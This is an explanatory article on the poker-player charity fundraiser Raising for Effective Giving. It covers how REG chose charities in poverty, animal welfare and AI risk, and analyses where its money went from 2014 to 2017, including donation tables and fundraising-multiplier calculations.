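# Raising for Effective Giving: How It Chose Charities and Where the Money Went

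## What REG was and what it first recommended in 2014

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) was a fundraising project for professional poker players. It launched in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, and its members promised at least 2% of their winnings to charities that REG judged to do an unusual amount of good per dollar. The idea came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or working time helps most, and then put it there. REG's parent organization, GBS Switzerland, was part of that movement and later became the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

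In its first year, REG raised money for charities working on very different problems. Some treated children in poor countries for parasites, some campaigned against factory farming, and one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did mathematical research on the risks of artificial intelligence.

### Why poker players

Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher, had been telling the public that some charities achieve far more than others. Many people disliked the message because calling some charities especially effective implies that others are less so. Goldstein reported in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (2014), written for the US broadcaster NPR, that Mannino went looking for people who had money, were comfortable with ranking things and were perhaps a little coldhearted. Around the same time, Liv Boeree, a British poker professional, was asking fellow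 players what they contributed to the world beyond winning. Mutual friends introduced them, and they launched REG with a few other people, according to Goldstein. EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* instead lists four poker players as the founders: Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Philipp Gruissem and Stefan Huber.

Poker players also make their living from expected value, the average result of a decision with each outcome weighted by its probability. A bet with positive expected value ("+EV" at the table) is worth making even if it usually loses, because it earns money over many hands. REG used this vocabulary when writing for its audience. In July 2014 the player Dan Colman won a large tournament, refused interviews and then wrote that poker harms most of the people who play it. REG published a reply, which its parent, GBS Schweiz, reposted as *Helping people through poker* (2014). REG argued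 that if Colman had not won, somebody else would have, so most of the harm would have happened anyway, and the other winner would probably have given less away. REG conceded that each new professional makes the game slightly more attractive to newcomers, but still thought that a professional who gave well would help far more people than he or she harmed.

Boeree had once won $1.6 million in a single event. Martin Jacobson wore a REG patch on his sleeve while winning the 2014 World Series Main Event and its $10 million first prize. 2% of that prize is $200,000.

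The 2% applied to gross winnings, before subtracting the large entry fees that tournament players pay, so the pledge took a larger share of net income. REG estimated that it usually came to 5–10% of net income, according to GiveWell's *Organizations promoting generous, effective giving* (January 2015). For a player with $500,000 in prizes, the minimum gift is $10,000, which is 5% of net income if the player keeps $200,000 after costs and 10% if the player keeps $100,000. A player with no winnings owed nothing, and Boeree told Goldstein in December that she had been in this position since the launch.

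### The causes and the evidence behind them

In *My Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2015), Michael Dickens, a donor who studied REG's accounts before deciding where to give, sorted the money REG had raised into categories. These include GiveWell's poverty charities, animal charities, MIRI, GBS Switzerland and a meta-charity, meaning an organization that helps other charities by evaluating them or raising money for them. REG counted all of these gifts as money it had raised, so a member could presumably meet the pledge with any of them. Donors could also support REG by giving to its parent organization and earmarking the gift for REG.

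The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) is the natural example for poverty. It buys insecticide-treated bed nets in bulk, and partner organizations hand them out in countries with high rates of malaria. Researchers have tested such nets in randomized trials, and GiveWell, a US nonprofit that investigates charities and publishes a short list of the best, thought there was strong evidence that they reduce deaths among young children. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012), a review updated in November 2013, puts the cost of buying and delivering one net at $6.13 and the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,400, or roughly 555 nets. GiveWell also checked whether people used the nets. Six months after a distribution in Malawi, AMF's partner there visited 6% of households and found a usage rate of 90%, although the partner was surveying its own work. GiveWell asked readers not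 to take the $3,400 literally, because several inputs were hard to estimate and the figure left out benefits such as preventing non-fatal cases.

REG's worked example in July 2014 was Deworm the World, which helps governments treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms. REG wrote that a donor giving $500 a year could protect 1,000 children, improve their health and "demonstrably" raise their school attendance and later earnings. GiveWell was more careful, writing in *Top Charities* (2013) that the worms "may" cause longer-term developmental problems. It also described the charity's work as advocacy and technical assistance to governments, so the link between a donor's $500 and 1,000 treated children is less direct than REG made it look. Fifty cents per child is also the cost of a treatment, so comparing it with AMF's $3,400 per life saved requires deciding how many treatments are worth one life.

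One example of an animal charity is The Humane League, which tries to reduce suffering on factory farms. Dickens thought it plausible that some charities of this type do at least ten times as much good as GiveWell's picks, though the evidence for them was much weaker. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) does for this field roughly what GiveWell does for poverty, but it could not afford the large randomized trials it wanted on its budget, which Dickens put at about $150,000 a year.

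REG's donors also gave to ACE, another meta-charity. Dickens thought funding its research could do good in three ways. ACE could discover better methods, produce stronger evidence for known ones and so win over sceptical donors, or find that a popular method fails. He valued the last least because, if donors then moved to GiveWell's charities, the gain could be no larger than what those charities achieve. He thought proof that an animal charity does ten times as much good would be far more valuable.

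MIRI is the hardest charity to evaluate, because nobody can run a trial of its work. On the donation site Every.org, under *Existential Risk*, it describes itself as doing foundational mathematical research to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. The argument for giving to it is that an AI catastrophe could kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a very small reduction in its probability would be worth more than a reliable but limited benefit today.

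### One calculation, several answers

A poker player can follow this argument without any new mathematics. Suppose the pot holds $900 and a call costs $100. At a 10% chance of winning, the call breaks even because the expected gain (0.10 × $900) and the expected loss (0.90 × $100) are both $90. Above 10%, the player should call, even if they will lose most of the time.

Now put $3,400 on the table. Given to AMF, by GiveWell's estimate, it saves one life. Given to MIRI, it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 7 billion people, about the world's population in 2014, by some amount *p*. The expected number of lives saved is *p* × 7 billion, so the two gifts are equal when *p* is one in 7 billion. If *p* is one in a billion, MIRI saves seven lives in expectation and wins easily. If it is one in 100 billion, MIRI saves 0.07 and loses by a factor of 14. Scaled up in proportion,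 the break-even point is $1 million of research that lowers the risk by about one in 24 million. (The numbers for MIRI are invented, purely to show how the calculation works.)

So the rule of giving where the expected good per dollar is highest can justify supporting either charity, but choosing between them requires a value for *p*. The comparison with poker is weaker here, because a professional learns the odds from many thousands of hands, while AI risk plays out only once and donors may never learn whether their estimate was right. Dickens quotes the effective altruist writer Jeff Kaufman, who argues that if MIRI's researchers are wrong about which mathematics will be useful, they have no way to find out, and everything will still seem to be going well. Dickens also cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's contrasting view that promising but unproven activities have produced a large share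 of the innovations that improved the world. Dickens himself favored backing such work where he could find indirect signs of competence. He also noted that he might be able to construct an argument that MIRI was 1,000 times better than anything else on his list, and that he should not give such an argument much weight.

The rule also doesn't specify whose welfare counts, and poker hand histories can't settle that. Including future generations makes the break-even *p* far smaller, and including chickens may put The Humane League ahead of AMF.

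GiveWell did not rely on the estimates alone, even among poverty charities. In *Our updated top charities*, from December 2014, its best guess was that bed nets and deworming did five to ten times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. It still kept GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households, on the list, and was more confident of that charity's impact than of any other's. A strict expected-value player would not give up so much expected impact for certainty, and Boeree seems to have taken this strict view. In an interview by Zhang (2016), *The poker pro who wants to save the world*, she argued that poker is a poor guide on risk aversion, and that a donor does better to back the one charity with the highest expected impact than to split the money. Her argument alone would support recommending only one charity, but a longer list makes sense for a fundraiser whose donors disagree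 about *p*, or about animals.

### What was on the list in 2014

The dated reports from REG's first months each give only part of the list. REG's post of 25 July names GiveWell as an evaluator to trust and Deworm the World as an example of a charity GiveWell recommended. GiveWell recommended three charities at the time: GiveDirectly, Deworm the World and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which also treats parasitic worms.

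AMF was not on GiveWell's list that summer. GiveWell had removed it in November 2013 because AMF had received more than $10 million on GiveWell's recommendation and had spent only a small part of it. GiveWell's doubt was about room for more funding, meaning how much more money a charity can use well, and not about the nets. Giving What We Can's *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) explained why that group, whose members pledge 10% of their income, was keeping AMF on its own list despite the same facts. GiveWell restored AMF at the start of December 2014, after AMF had committed about $8.4 million to new distributions. Goldstein's broadcast, which includes bed nets in REG's list, aired on 24 December, so by then REG and GiveWell agreed. If REG recommended AMF in July, it was departing from GiveWell's explicit position.

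Goldstein describes "a handful of charities" and gives cost per life saved as one key criterion. That criterion suits bed nets but doesn't explain why REG would recommend an animal charity or an AI institute. He mentions neither, but a short radio piece has room for only a few examples, so the omission is weak evidence that they weren't on the list. A month later, GiveWell described a broader group, a mix of its own recommendations and unnamed "effective-altruism-associated organizations".

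The accounts Dickens compiled are more informative about animal charities. By the last quarter of 2014, REG had raised money for ACE, for groups promoting vegetarianism, and for less conventional organizations, among which he mentions Animal Ethics and the Nonhuman Rights Project. All the vegetarian groups were either ACE recommendations or its second-tier "standout" charities, so REG seems to have relied on ACE's judgment there much as it relied on GiveWell's on poverty.

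It is unclear whether MIRI was on the list from the start. Later reference accounts include it among REG's charities and cite an article of 11 July 2014 on the news site Pokerfuse, which would put MIRI on the list within days of the launch, but this evidence is second-hand. Dickens's figures show no money for MIRI until the second quarter of 2015, though a charity can be listed for months before anyone picks it. REG did not take its view of MIRI from GiveWell's top charities, since GiveWell considered only proven programs for the global poor.

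### REG, its parent and the Foundational Research Institute

REG's parent organisation also had a research project, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. In Reducing Suffering's *My donations past and present*, Brian Tomasik, who was working for FRI in 2014, described it as a collaboration with friends in Switzerland and endorsed donations to MIRI. FRI later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the *Wiki List of EA related organisations* lists it with REG as an EAF project.

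FRI does not appear in any of the dated accounts of REG's 2014 recommendations, though money could still have reached it through gifts to GBS Switzerland, which REG counted in its totals. When REG or EAF later advised donors to support EAF or FRI, it was recommending a related organization, which matters when judging that advice. People inside an organization may well know best what its research is worth, but they also have an interest in the answer, and in this case outsiders could do little to check. Dickens looked into FRI in 2015 and could not tell what it did besides publish essays, or how much more money it could use. He said he would more seriously consider donating if FRI were more open about how it spent donors' money.

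## Where the first $617,000 went, 2014 to mid-2015

REG was more open about its money than FRI was. It published quarterly reports on how much it had raised and for which charities, and Dickens (2015) sorted the money in the first four reports into six categories. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars, and the last column shows each category's share of the total.

| Recipient | 2014 Q3 | 2014 Q4 | 2015 Q1 | 2015 Q2 | Total | Share |
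|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland | 18 | 126 | 4 | 30 | 178 | 29% |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 4% |
| Vegetarian advocacy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 16% |
| Speculative groups | 0 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 45 | 7% |
| MIRI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 53 | 9% |
| Other | 20 | 93 | 53 | 50 | 216 | 35% |
| Total | 38 | 369 | 57 | 153 | 617 | 100% |

Most of the money in "other" went to GiveWell's top charities, mainly AMF, so global poverty was probably the largest cause. "Speculative" is Dickens's label for the less conventional animal groups, such as Animal Ethics. Together with ACE and the vegetarian groups, they received 28%. MIRI received its entire 9% in the second quarter of 2015, when it got slightly more than any other category.

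Another 29% went to GBS Switzerland, REG's parent organization. Some of this may have paid for REG itself, since donors could earmark gifts to GBS Switzerland for REG, but the table gives no breakdown. The table also has no row for FRI. Gifts to it could be included in the GBS figure, or possibly under "speculative", because Dickens discusses FRI and Animal Ethics together elsewhere in his essay. The 9% for far-future work is therefore a minimum.

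### Martin Jacobson's gift

REG raised 60% of the money in the last quarter of 2014, when Martin Jacobson won the World Series of Poker Main Event. He reportedly gave $250,000, or 2.5% of his $10 million prize, which is consistent with the "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in Goldstein's broadcast. That is 41% of what REG raised in its first year, so how he divided it could have determined the charities' shares throughout the table.

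Two parts of the gift can be traced, and both went to animal groups. In February 2015, Mercy For Animals, which campaigns against factory farming, announced that Jacobson would match donations up to $25,000 (Diederich, 2015, *Double the Love for Farmed Animals*). The appeal raised $77,864, so supporters gave more than enough to claim the full match. Animal Ethics ran a similar appeal until 12 April, for which REG offered to match up to $25,000 from Jacobson's donation. Both charities said they were on REG's recommended list.

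The rest takes some guesswork. The Mercy For Animals appeal ended in the first quarter of 2015, but Dickens's table shows no money for vegetarian advocacy in that quarter. REG probably recorded Jacobson's money when he gave it, before the matching began. That would fit the figures for late 2014, which show exactly $25,000 for speculative groups, $25,000 for ACE and $100,000 for vegetarian advocacy. The $100,000 could be four more gifts of $25,000. If all of that was Jacobson's, he supplied $150,000 of the $170,000 that animal groups received in 2014. The remaining $100,000 of his gift must then have gone to GBS Switzerland and to "other", and none to MIRI.

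If this reading is right, REG would have raised $367,000 without Jacobson's gift. Animal charities would have received 5% of the money instead of 28%, and MIRI 14% instead of 9%. GiveWell noted that the third-place finisher in the same tournament was also a REG member. That player may have made a large gift too, which could also explain the round numbers. Either way, the animal charities' share depended heavily on the result of one tournament.

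Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) also had a claim to this money. According to its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2015), the minutes for July, the directors discussed whether to include a "REG donation" in ACE's own money moved and were unsure which figure to publish as the main one. Both organizations' claims are reasonable, because REG persuades players to give and ACE's research helps decide where the money goes. But anyone who adds their totals together may count some gifts twice.

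### Dickens's weighted multiplier

Dickens wanted to know whether a donor should give to REG or directly to one of the charities it raised money for. The usual measure is the fundraising multiplier, which is money moved divided by expenses. REG spent $52,318 in 2014, and Dickens extrapolated from this to $100,000 for all four quarters, which gives a multiplier of about 6. (He quotes 10 for 2014 alone, although his table and that year's expenses give a little under 8.)

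Each dollar given to REG therefore seemed to raise six dollars for charity. But Dickens thought some of those charities did far more good than others, and $6 for a weak charity can be worth less than $1 for a strong one, so he gave each category a weight, with 1 for the best. With a weight of 1 for MIRI and 0.1 for "other," which includes AMF, $10 for AMF counts the same as $1 for MIRI.

He did this twice. One set of weights reflected his own view at the time, that AI safety mattered most. He made the other set to see what would happen if animal welfare and spreading good values mattered more, with ACE as the best charity. In thousands of dollars, the sums are:

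| Recipient | Raised | AI weight | Weighted amount | Animal weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland | 178 | 0.2 | 35.6 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 1 | 25.0 |
| Vegetarian advocacy | 100 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 |
| Speculative groups | 45 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| MIRI | 53 | 1 | 53.0 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| Other | 216 | 0.1 | 21.6 | 0.1 | 21.6 |
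| Total | 617 | | 156.2 | | 145.3 |

Dividing the totals by $100,000 of expenses gives multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.45. So on Dickens's own view, $10 spent by REG was worth about as much as $16 given to MIRI. A third of that value came from the $53,000 that MIRI received, and without it REG would barely have broken even.

In a comment under the essay, Dickens wondered whether 0.05 would be a better weight for GiveWell's charities than 0.1. Using 0.05 for the whole "other" row subtracts $10,800 and lowers the multipliers to about 1.45 and 1.35. He then doubted the change because he couldn't really tell the difference between MIRI being 10 times better than AMF and 100 times better.

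REG appealed to Dickens because he didn't have to settle whether AI or animals came first. If he gives $10 to MIRI, it is worth $10 on the AI weights but only $2 on the animal weights. If he gives it to ACE, it is worth $5 on the AI weights and $10 on the animal weights. An even split is worth $7.50 and $6, so he loses something whichever view is right. Giving the $10 to REG is worth about $15.60 and $14.50, more than any of the other options on both views. Dickens thought it was probably a coincidence that the two REG figures were so close.

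Dickens also preferred REG to Charity Science, another fundraiser in the movement, because of these weights. Charity Science claimed to raise $9 for every $1 it spent, but it focused on GiveWell's charities, and at a weight of 0.1 that $9 is worth 90 cents. He considered splitting his money between REG and MIRI, in case he was relying too much on meta-charities, but gave his whole donation budget for 2015 to REG.

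### Objections to the calculation

Dickens acknowledged that the weights were guesses, and he deliberately kept them close together because he had little confidence in them. Keeping them close favored REG. REG spent about $100,000 and raised $53,000 for MIRI, so each dollar given to REG produced 53 cents for MIRI, and it produced 25 cents for ACE. Dickens noted in a footnote that both ratios were below one. REG therefore beat a direct gift only for donors who placed substantial value on several of the causes. Someone who fully accepted the argument that MIRI was 1,000 times better than everything else would have done better to give to MIRI directly.

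The multipliers also depend on the weight for GBS Switzerland, and Dickens didn't explain why he chose 0.2. If the parent's other work was worth nothing, the multipliers fall to 1.2 and 1.1. If "other" is also given a weight of 0.05, they fall to 1.1 and just under 1.

REG's results look less stable when 2014 and the first half of 2015 are considered separately. On Dickens's assumptions, REG spent about $48,000 in the first half of 2015 and raised $210,000, an unweighted multiplier of 4.4. Dickens had written that he would probably not donate if the multiplier dropped to 5 and REG didn't raise more for far-future charities. REG did raise more for those charities, through the gifts to MIRI, and with the AI weights its multiplier was about the same in both periods, at 1.5 and 1.6. With the animal weights, it fell from 2.1 in 2014 to 0.8 in 2015, so on those two quarters alone, a donor who put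 animals first would have done better by giving directly to ACE. But two quarters are a small sample, and they leave out the end of the year, when REG had done best.

Dickens also acknowledged that past gifts to MIRI and animal charities might not continue, but he was reassured because REG had raised the money from a number of people over multiple quarters. But all of MIRI's money came in one quarter. All the money for ACE and the vegetarian groups came in another, and Jacobson may have given most of it. Dickens was also optimistic because Ruairi Donnelly, REG's executive director, told him privately that REG was meeting more donors who wanted to fund far-future work. Donnelly was in a good position to know, but also ran the charity that Dickens was thinking of funding.

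These figures all assume that REG caused every gift it counted. One commenter argued that REG's founders were enthusiastic fundraisers who would have raised some of the money without an organization. Dickens thought this kind of problem was smaller for REG than for similar groups, because most of the players had no earlier connection to effective altruism and would almost certainly have picked much less effective charities. The blog post *2015 donations* makes a similar case. Its author, who gave REG $5,000, was sceptical of most fundraising charities but liked that REG counted only money already donated, and believed poker players had given very little before.

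Neither of them had data on what the players used to give, but we can calculate how much of the money REG must have caused. With the AI weights, REG beats a direct gift if at least 64% of the weighted total would not have been given without REG. With the animal weights, the threshold is 69%.

### Could REG use more money?

A commenter on Dickens's essay pointed out that even if REG had done well with its first $100,000, it might not do as well with the next, and that a small budget is not strong evidence that a charity can use more money. A member of REG's team replied that it had about six months of reserves and wanted twelve. It had also turned down someone with ten years' experience in the poker industry and a marketing background because it lacked the funds. Another commenter reported second-hand that, a year earlier, two people involved had thought the 1.5 full-time staff then working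 on REG were enough. REG's plans had grown since then.

In a follow-up post, *More on REG's Room for More Funding* (2015), Dickens concluded that REG could probably make good use of another $100,000, but he was less confident about anything beyond that. REG told him that about 70% of high-earning poker players had already heard of it, though it had never been in personal contact with many of them, and personal contact worked best. Dickens wouldn't have been surprised if returns fell quickly once REG had doubled in size.

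Much therefore depended on whether REG could repeat its success outside poker. It was starting with daily fantasy sports, in which people pay to pick teams of real athletes and win money if those athletes play well. Dickens expected these players to join at about the same rate as poker players. New York had just declared the games illegal gambling, but he thought this made REG only about 4% less attractive. Using numbers he said he had made up, he assumed that the ruling would shrink the market by 20% and that 20% of REG's money moved would come from that market (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

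A commenter named Alasdair disagreed about both the players and the law. Alasdair argued that top poker players are minor celebrities who care about their image and constantly meet one another, while top fantasy players tend to work alone and have no public profile, so REG could rely less on reputation and social ties. Alasdair also expected that other states might follow New York, and noted that one operator had already pulled out of all but four. Dickens accepted that the difference in players could make fundraising substantially harder. Someone replying for REG called the legal problems significant, said that little time had gone into fantasy sports so far, and was more excited about new work in trading and finance.

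Dickens was recommending REG to "small donors", and readers asked how small he meant. One of them planned to give about $38,000 more that year, which would have filled over a third of the gap. Another commenter estimated from survey data and ACE's donor numbers that anyone giving less than $5,000 didn't need to coordinate with others. A third suggested waiting until REG had finished fundraising and then covering any shortfall.

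Dickens later added an update at the top of the post, which he had written before the winter fundraising season. He said he no longer knew enough about REG's finances to judge whether it needed more money, and that he would not give more himself without first learning how REG could use it.

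## More money for AI risk research, 2016 to 2017

At the end of 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) published its plans for 2018. It aimed to raise as much money as possible for the most effective charities, particularly those working on poverty, animal suffering and the risks of future technologies. It gave "special priority" to projects that would improve the quality of the long-term future.

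EAF's vision was a world without extreme suffering, and it was especially worried about s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It therefore cared about the quality of the future as well as whether there would be one. But REG's donors didn't have to share this priority, and REG continued to recommend charities for all three causes.

### Changes to the list

In 2016, Liv Boeree told the Huffington Post that REG raised money for poverty alleviation, animal welfare and the prevention of future suffering. Her examples were AMF, Sentience Politics and FRI, respectively. A later poker news story, *Liv Boeree Donates Half a Million of Historic WSOP Score to Fight Factory Farming*, quotes the remark. FRI was probably a new addition, since no dated account from 2014 includes it.

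Two of Boeree's three examples were projects of EAF, REG's parent organization. Sentience Politics, which ran ballot initiatives for animals in Switzerland, was part of EAF until 2017, and FRI was still part of it. Players who followed these examples would have been funding their advisers' colleagues. Boeree didn't mention MIRI, but she named only one charity per cause, so this is little reason to think REG had dropped MIRI.

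REG redesigned its website in mid-2017. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* mentions the redesign but does not list REG's charities, so it is unclear whether REG removed any. REG probably added the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) that year, a research group at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. FHI received money through one of REG's two new company partnerships.

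### PokerStars and 888poker

PokerStars and 888poker, the two largest online poker sites, had both started working with REG by April 2017, according to the EA Newsletter (2017), a digest of effective altruism news. PokerStars gave about $230,000, or 72% of the two companies' total, to MIRI and FHI through its two largest online events of the year. 888poker gave $90,000 to organizations that GiveWell recommended. EAF described MIRI and FHI's work as AI safety, although FHI also studied other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

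It isn't clear from EAF's account who picked the recipients. EAF wrote that both sites "support REG's recommendations", so the options presumably came from REG, but the two companies funded very different causes. Perhaps each company chose what it liked from REG's list, in which case the larger gift mainly reflects PokerStars's preferences. Or REG may have suggested different charities to each, which would be good evidence that it was steering money towards far-future causes.

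The PokerStars money was more than four times the $53,000 that MIRI received in REG's first four quarters. It was also a little under a quarter of the "just over a million" dollars that REG raised in 2017 before its year-end matching challenge.

Boeree and Igor Kurganov won a team event at the World Series of Poker and donated half of the $273,964 prize. Ben Pollak finished third in the Main Event and donated $105,000. These three players and the two companies gave about $560,000, more than half of the money raised before the challenge. EAF did not report which charities the players chose.

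### The matching challenge

The poker professional Dan Smith had already run a charity drive in December 2016 that raised $1.7 million from 134 people, according to Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive*. Martin and Tom Crowley, brothers who had made their money in daily fantasy sports, gave more than $1 million of this. AMF received the most of any charity, $287,535, according to PokerGO News' *Smith scores seven figures for charity*. REG reported raising a little over $1.4 million in all of 2016, so it can't have counted the whole drive.

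Smith and the Crowleys ran a bigger drive in December 2017, this time in partnership with REG. They offered to match donations to ten organizations dollar for dollar, at first up to $1 million and later up to $2 million. Card Player reported that they announced the challenge on 9 December and that donors had used up the full amount by 28 December. Another poker player, Fedor Holz, then added $250,000. The four provided $2.25 million and other donors gave the same amount, for a total of $4.5 million.

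MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge* (2017) lists the ten organizations by cause, and the EA Newsletter (2018) names the five that received the most.

| Cause | Organizations | Amounts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | AMF, GiveDirectly, Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, Helen Keller International's vitamin A program | AMF and GiveDirectly: more than $500,000 each |
| Criminal justice reform | Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, Massachusetts Bail Fund, Just City Memphis | None |
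| Animal welfare | The Good Food Institute, Effective Altruism Funds' animal welfare fund | More than $500,000 each |
| Global catastrophic risk | MIRI | More than $500,000 |

The players seem to have chosen most of the list themselves. Smith explained the choices on his personal blog, and Ben Paynter reported in the business magazine Fast Company that four of them were among GiveWell's top picks. Other evaluators in the movement, including Animal Charity Evaluators, had vetted the rest. Bail funds, which pay for people to get out of jail while they wait for trial, don't fit any of the three causes in EAF's plans, and the Massachusetts fund had already been in Smith's 2016 drive. FRI, the project closest to EAF's stated priority, was not on the list.

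The sums for each cause are incomplete. The five organizations with reported amounts together received more than $2.5 million, which leaves up to $2 million unexplained. For the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) gives a total of $416,000, while the newsletter gives $500,000. The lower figure may leave out some of the matching money.

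The players had capped their match for MIRI at $300,000, and its donors reached the cap within two weeks. Donations and matching funds for MIRI came to $600,000, or 13% of the challenge's total. This percentage is a poor guide to MIRI's popularity, because its supporters might have claimed more matching funds without the cap.

MIRI's fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target. Cryptocurrency, whose price had risen sharply that year, made up 66% of the money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970. The players' $300,000 was 12% of the total.

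### From $5 million to $3.6 million

REG moved $686,096 to its recommended charities in the first half of 2017, according to the EA Newsletter of September that year. By early December the total was just over $1 million, and the fundraising challenge that month then added $4.5 million. REG reported raising $5 million in the second half of the year, so about 90% of that came from the challenge.

REG then reduced the $5 million to $3.6 million to account for what donors would have given anyway. Adding the first half of the year gives a total of $4.3 million. REG's expenses were a little over $200,000, and the EA Newsletter of February 2018 reported a fundraising multiplier of about 20. Without the adjustment, it would have been about 28. A year earlier, the newsletter had reported a multiplier of 17 for 2016, on expenses of $80,000, though it is unclear whether REG adjusted that figure in the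 same way.

EAF's rule was to count only money that people would otherwise have given far less effectively, or not at all. If a regular MIRI donor gave $1,000 during the challenge and Smith and the Crowleys added another $1,000, REG could reasonably count the second $1,000, but the donor would probably have given the first anyway. MIRI had received almost $700,000 from 137 donors by 14 December, only a few days into the challenge, so clearly many of its supporters didn't need a match to give.

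REG doesn't explain in the newsletter how it calculated the $1.4 million reduction. If REG subtracted all of it from the $2.25 million that ordinary donors gave in the challenge, it assumed that 62% of their money would have gone to similar charities anyway, and it took full credit for the players' $2.25 million. REG would then have been generous to itself, because the Crowleys had given over $1 million through Smith's drive the year before, and Smith may have done more than REG to persuade them.

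EAF was stricter about counting gifts from major donors it had advised, who it expected would give $10–20 million in 2018. It left all of this money out of its fundraising totals because it thought there was a greater than 75% chance that the vast bulk of it would have been donated without its help.

Counting only the $1 million raised before the challenge, REG's multiplier for 2017 would have been about 5 instead of 20. At that level, Dickens would probably not have donated unless REG raised more for far-future charities.

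REG was now raising much more for them. In 2017, the challenge alone produced about $3 for MIRI per dollar of REG's expenses, up from 53 cents in REG's first year. If MIRI's own supporters would have given their half anyway, the figure falls to about $1.50, to which the PokerStars gift adds an unknown amount. REG could have been a good choice even for a donor who valued only AI research, if it deserved at least two thirds of the credit for the players' match. That is a large share, given Smith's role and the Crowleys' earlier gifts.

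At least about 15% of the money REG raised in 2017 went to AI risk: $600,000 to MIRI from the challenge and $230,000 from PokerStars, or $830,000 of the roughly $5.7 million raised before the adjustment. In REG's first four quarters, the share was 9%. The true figure for 2017 could be much higher, since some of the individual players' gifts may also have gone to MIRI or FHI, but the reported totals aren't broken down by cause. For 2016 there isn't enough information to calculate even a minimum.

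### The limits of the poker model

REG had its best year while EAF was becoming less confident that REG could grow. EAF concluded that extra work in the poker world no longer increased donations by much, and that most of the money came from a few very large gifts. It had also tried the same model in fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate giving, consulting and finance, with little success. EAF admitted that it could have reached this conclusion a few months earlier from the data it had.

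Dickens was therefore too optimistic about recruiting fantasy sports players. But two of the main donors in REG's record year did come from fantasy sports. They had joined through a poker professional's charity drive, which fits Alasdair's point about social ties.

EAF decided to limit its poker work to the most important opportunities and spend more time advising wealthy individuals and foundations. It set REG a 2018 fundraising target of $2 million, less than half of what REG had just raised.

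### What EAF's other donors chose

EAF also ran a service for donors who already knew where they wanted to give. It let people in Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US make tax-deductible gifts to more than 30 organizations. The service handled over $1 million in 2017, separately from REG. Roughly 90% went to poverty charities, about 5% to animal and environmental charities, and about 5% to AI safety and meta-charities combined.

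These donors were mostly following their own preferences. EAF suspected that the tax savings had led to more than $100,000 in additional donations, which implies that people would have given most of the money without the service. The donors overwhelmingly chose charities that fight poverty, even though EAF gave special priority to the long-term future. In REG's first year, by comparison, the category that included GiveWell's charities received only 35%.

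The figures are weak evidence that people choose poverty when left alone and AI when REG advises them. They measure money, so a few rich donors could have determined the 90%. The service's users were also a particular group, since people who could already deduct a direct gift didn't need it. MIRI is a tax-exempt charity in the US and encouraged American donors to give through its own website, so many of its supporters would not have appeared in EAF's figures. And much of REG's AI money in 2017 came from one company and three matching donors, who may have favored MIRI before REG recommended it.

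## Recommendations centred on suffering risks, 2018 to the present

At the end of 2018, EAF published advice for donors who wanted to reduce s-risks above all else. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) has this order:

1. EAF itself
2. The EAF Fund, formerly the "REG Fund", which made grants to other organizations and to individuals
3. MIRI
4. Charities that try to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, and charities that work on the suffering of wild animals

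This advice came from REG's parent organization, EAF, and was only for donors who shared EAF's priority. EAF sent everyone else to a separate guide. The list doesn't include AMF, GiveDirectly or the other poverty charities that REG was still raising money for.

The animal charities ranked low because EAF thought the nonhuman minds involved in most s-risks would most likely be digital. Persuading people to care about chickens might make them readier to care about such minds, but EAF considered it more direct to influence how people build AI. EAF also found it very plausible that wild animals account for most of the suffering in the world today, but it thought the best case for funding work to help them rested on the belief that attempts to improve the long-term future are bound to fail.

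One of the wild-animal groups on the list, Wild Animal Suffering Research, was itself an EAF project. It became independent in January 2019, when it merged with another group on the list, Utility Farm.

### How much suffering has to count

EAF started from the view that the long-term future matters far more than the present, and that AI has a significant chance of transforming civilization soon. A donor who agreed could still put preventing human extinction first, because extinction would rule out an immensely good future. EAF thought the choice between preventing extinction and reducing s-risks depended on how much more weight the donor gives to suffering than to happiness, and on how likely very bad futures are compared with very good ones. It estimated that very bad futures are about 100 times less likely.

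Suppose a very good future has a probability of 50% and a very bad one 0.5%, and the bad future would contain as much suffering as the good one would contain happiness. Only the ratio between the two probabilities comes from EAF. One donation makes the good future a tenth more likely, which adds 5 percentage points to its probability. Another makes the bad future a tenth less likely, which removes 0.05 points. The second donation is worth as much as the first only if suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness.

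The required weight falls to 50 if the first donation works by preventing extinction, because survival also keeps the bad future possible. At that weight, the bad future cancels half the value of the good one, and removing a tenth of the bad future is worth exactly as much as a tenth of the value that remains. Above a weight of 100, human survival has a negative value in this calculation. The Effective Altruism Foundation later wrote guidelines on discussing pessimistic views of the future, and said it was responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritize s-risks through its writing shared its commitment to cooperation and nonviolence.

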